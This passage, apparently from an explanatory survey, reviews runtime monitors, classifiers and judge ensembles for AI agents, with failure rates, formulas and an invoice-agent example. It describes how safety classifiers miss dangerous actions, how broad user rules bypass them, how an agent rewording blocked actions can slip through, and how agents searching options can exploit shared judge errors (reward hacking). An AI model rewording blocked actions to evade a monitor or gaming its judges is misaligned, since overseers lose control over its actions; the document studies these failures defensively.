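Monitors report their results in different terms, such as "violation" or "unsafe destination", so AgenticRV translates each result into permit, reject, inconclusive or error. Developers choose how to settle conflicts between monitors. They can require unanimity or give some monitors priority. In the experiment, a rejection by either monitor blocked the action.

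They also determine what happens when a monitor crashes or misses its deadline. A fail-open policy lets the action through, while a fail-closed policy blocks it. A late verdict can't change a decision AgenticRV has already made, but it can prompt a later response. If a monitor has missed some events, AgenticRV marks it as out of sync instead of relying on its incomplete record.

An invoice agent could reasonably fail closed on payments and fail open on supplier lookups. When an agent fails closed, each added critic increases the share of calls blocked by timeouts. If four critics each time out independently on 1% of calls, timeouts alone will block about 4% of calls.

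Monitors must also distinguish attempted actions from completed ones. Suppose the invoice agent requests a payment without approval, a monitor blocks it, and the manager then approves the payment. A monitor that enforces "never request an unapproved payment" has already recorded a permanent violation, so it may block the approved payment too. Resetting the monitor could erase the approval along with the violation. AgenticRV can keep the failed attempt in its audit log while a separate check judges the current request by what has actually happened.

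*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* proves that such a check prevents every unsafe action if every action passes through it, it rejects every unsafe request, its blocks work, and it handles requests one at a time. If it checks two $600 payments at the same moment against a monthly limit of $1,000, it could allow both because neither has gone through yet.

### Cheap checks first

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a commercial service with three layers. The first uses statistical and small machine-learning models to scan the agent's sessions for outliers. The second analyses the flagged sessions and explains its verdicts in ordinary language, and the third examines individual tool calls. The service reads logs separately from the agent's work, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it also can't stop an action such as a payment.

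The overview gives no recall or false-alarm rate, so customers have to measure these themselves. In fault E, for example, the agent pays the wrong invoice. The payment looks routine, so the first layer would probably not flag it, and the second layer would then never compare the invoice with the request. Sending a random sample of unflagged runs to the second layer would at least show how often the first layer misses faults like this.

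Claude Code's classifier has two stages, which use the same model and the same input except for a final instruction telling the second stage to reason carefully. Based on Anthropic's published miss and false-alarm rates, the second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of the dangerous actions the first stage had correctly flagged. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the miss rate rose from 1.8% after the first stage to 5.7% after both.

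In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the project's shared history, even though the user never mentioned overwriting it.

Dangerous commands can also bypass a classifier when a user's own rules allow them. By June 2026, Anthropic found that almost half of active command-line users had written rules allowing shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run any code. Auto mode ignores those broad rules so that the commands still reach the classifier.

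A more expensive second stage isn't always more accurate. In Advani's study of false successes, most language-model judges did little better than guessing, so as a second stage they would discard the word counter's correct alarms almost as often as its false ones. For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends comparing the run directly with the state of the system the agent was working on.

### Critics that miss the same faults

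In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, a language-model classifier missed 116 planted commands, and the testers stopped only six of them. They would have stopped about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier flagged would have raised recall from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested running one of the two cheap, classifier-like models, Jev or Perplexity's Decider, before a language-model judge. If the first model was confident, its verdict stood. Otherwise, the language model decided. This beats using the language model alone only if the first model is confidently right in enough cases where the language model would be wrong. Jev had few such cases because it and the language model often made the same mistakes.

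With the faster, cheaper language models as the second stage, the largest gain over the best single judge was 2.7 percentage points. That figure overstates the benefit because it used a confidence threshold chosen on the test data. In the main test, with thresholds set on separate data, sequences that started with Jev did worse than the best single judge on six of nine datasets. Juries of several judges weren't reliably better than their best member.

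On most datasets, the sequences matched the best language-model judge for less than half its cost. The judges graded essays, chatbot replies and similar texts, so the savings on agent runs could differ.

Chen (2026) states in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that any method for picking one of several models' answers can be right at most 1 − β of the time, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Similarly, no vote among critics can catch a fault that all of them miss.

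The correlation between pairs of critics isn't enough to determine β. Suppose there are four equally common types of fault:

| | Critic 1 misses | Critic 2 misses | Critic 3 misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team | Types 1 and 2 | Types 1 and 3 | Types 1 and 4 | 25% of faults |
| Second team | Types 3 and 4 | Types 2 and 4 | Types 2 and 3 | None |

In both teams, each critic misses half the faults, and any two critics both miss a quarter of them, as two independent critics would. But the second team can catch every fault, whereas no critic in the first can catch type 1 faults. A company therefore needs to count the faults that all its critics miss.

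Chen analyzed the results of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and mistakes in the answer key could account for some of these failures.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have average correlation φ, the number is

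k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The nine together scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% on three datasets, while the best single judge scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. The researcher deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the shared answers counted as errors may be reasonable.

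### Searching for what the critics will accept

Shared errors matter more when an agent tries many options and keeps the one its critics rate highest. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this case. In a simple version, each judge's score is the true quality plus an error c shared by all the judges and an error u of its own. If the scores of J judges are averaged, the variance of the error is

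Var(c) + Var(u) / J.

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. Disagreement among the judges also depends only on u, so they can agree perfectly and all be wrong. If every judge overrates confident reports by two points, the scores are the same as if those reports were two points better. Only outside evidence, such as the bank's records, can distinguish the two cases.

Now suppose the agent picks the highest-rated of K options. If large errors are rare enough, and leaving aside any constant bias, the expected overrating of the chosen option is at most

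√(2v ln K),

where v is the variance of the average error. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. With 32 options, the limit is 2.6 for one judge, 2.1 for four, and still about 1.9 for an unlimited number.

Afrin and Shihab also tested five real judges on 120 school mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each from a small language model. The answer with the highest average score was correct for 10.0% of the problems, about three percentage points better than the average for single judges. But at least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems. The answers came from a very weak model, so the test is weak evidence about agents built on stronger ones.

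An agent that keeps rewording a blocked action is searching in a similar way. If a classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and the agent makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Real attempts resemble each other, so they aren't independent, and a blocked agent often finds a safe alternative instead. Still, the calculation supports having a person take over after a limited number of blocks, as Claude Code does.

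### Calling an advisor only when needed

A critic can raise an alarm without blocking the agent. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, which combines a rule-based monitor with a language-model advisor. Before each step runs, the monitor checks for ten kinds of drift, such as repeating a cycle of actions, submitting a fix without testing it, or spending more than seven steps in one phase.

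When the monitor detects drift, the advisor reads the recent steps and suggests what to do next. If the advisor has given advice within the last five steps, the agent receives a standard message instead. LivePlan blocks the more serious kinds of drift, up to five times in a row, and lets the agent continue after less serious kinds.

Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan with the agent alone, with standard messages only, and with the same advisor called every five steps. These are the shares of software problems solved on SWE-bench Pro:

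| Agent's model | Agent alone | Standard messages | Advisor every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

LivePlan outperformed the regular advisor because it caused fewer new failures. Across the three agents, the regular advisor helped solve 99 problems that the agent had failed alone, but made it fail 44 that it had solved alone. With LivePlan, those numbers were 92 and 11.

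The monitor isn't good at separating sound runs from faulty ones. With MiniMax, it called the advisor on 83% of the problems, so it must have done so on at least two-thirds of the problems the agent could solve alone. This did little harm because most of the drift it found led only to advice.

Much of the improvement probably came from the advisors' knowledge, since they were stronger models than the agents. Some of it may also be luck, since an agent can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. On problems where two runs of the agent alone had the same outcome, LivePlan's gains shrank from 5–15 points to 3–10, but it still did best.

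### When the response costs more than the fault

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) found that an accurate critic can make an agent perform much worse. The critic predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted one, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On one set of questions, this cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%, while GLM-4.7's fell by at most four percentage points.

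They calculate the change in the success rate as

pr − (1 − p)d,

where p is the share of tasks that fail without the critic, r is the share of those that the response rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful tasks that it spoils. The response helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d).

Suppose an invoice agent fails on 2% of its tasks. If the response rescues 20% of those failures but spoils 10% of the tasks that would have succeeded, the success rate falls by 9.4 percentage points. To break even, the response could spoil only about 0.4% of the tasks that would have succeeded.

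Qwen3-8B failed 89% of simulated household tasks in a pilot, and the formula predicted that intervention would help. In the full test, the model's success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with intervention. The measured values of r and d partly reflect chance, because an agent may fail a task the second time even without interference. A company can still compare overall success with and without the critic in a small trial, as Vasudev and colleagues recommend.

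Even a critic that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success on the question-answering tasks by at most 4 to 8 points. One agent succeeded 57% of the time with no intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% with random interventions at the same rate as the critic's. Most of the harm therefore came from the interruptions themselves.

Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have gained 7 to 11 points. That works for answering questions, but not for an agent that pays invoices, because running it twice would pay the same invoice twice.

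Dubey had more success with repairs. After an alarm, the system returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts and let it continue. This fixed 45% of failures, compared with 16% for a control that sampled again, and raised overall success from 52% to 73%. These figures imply that the repairs spoiled very few runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The most effective version told the agent which check had failed but didn't supply the right values.

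The cost of a fault matters as well as its frequency. If an alarm has probability q of being correct, a response is worthwhile when

q × loss prevented > (1 − q) × cost of a needless response.

Suppose an alarm is right 10% of the time and a manager's review costs $20. Each review then wastes $18 on average, because 90% of the alarms are false. For a possible $5,000 fraud, a review saves $500 on average, so the company should hold the payment. For 40 lookups that may waste 50 cents in total, a review saves 5 cents on average, so an automatic limit makes more sense.

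An automatic retry can be the most expensive response of all if the agent repeats a payment that the bank has already sent.
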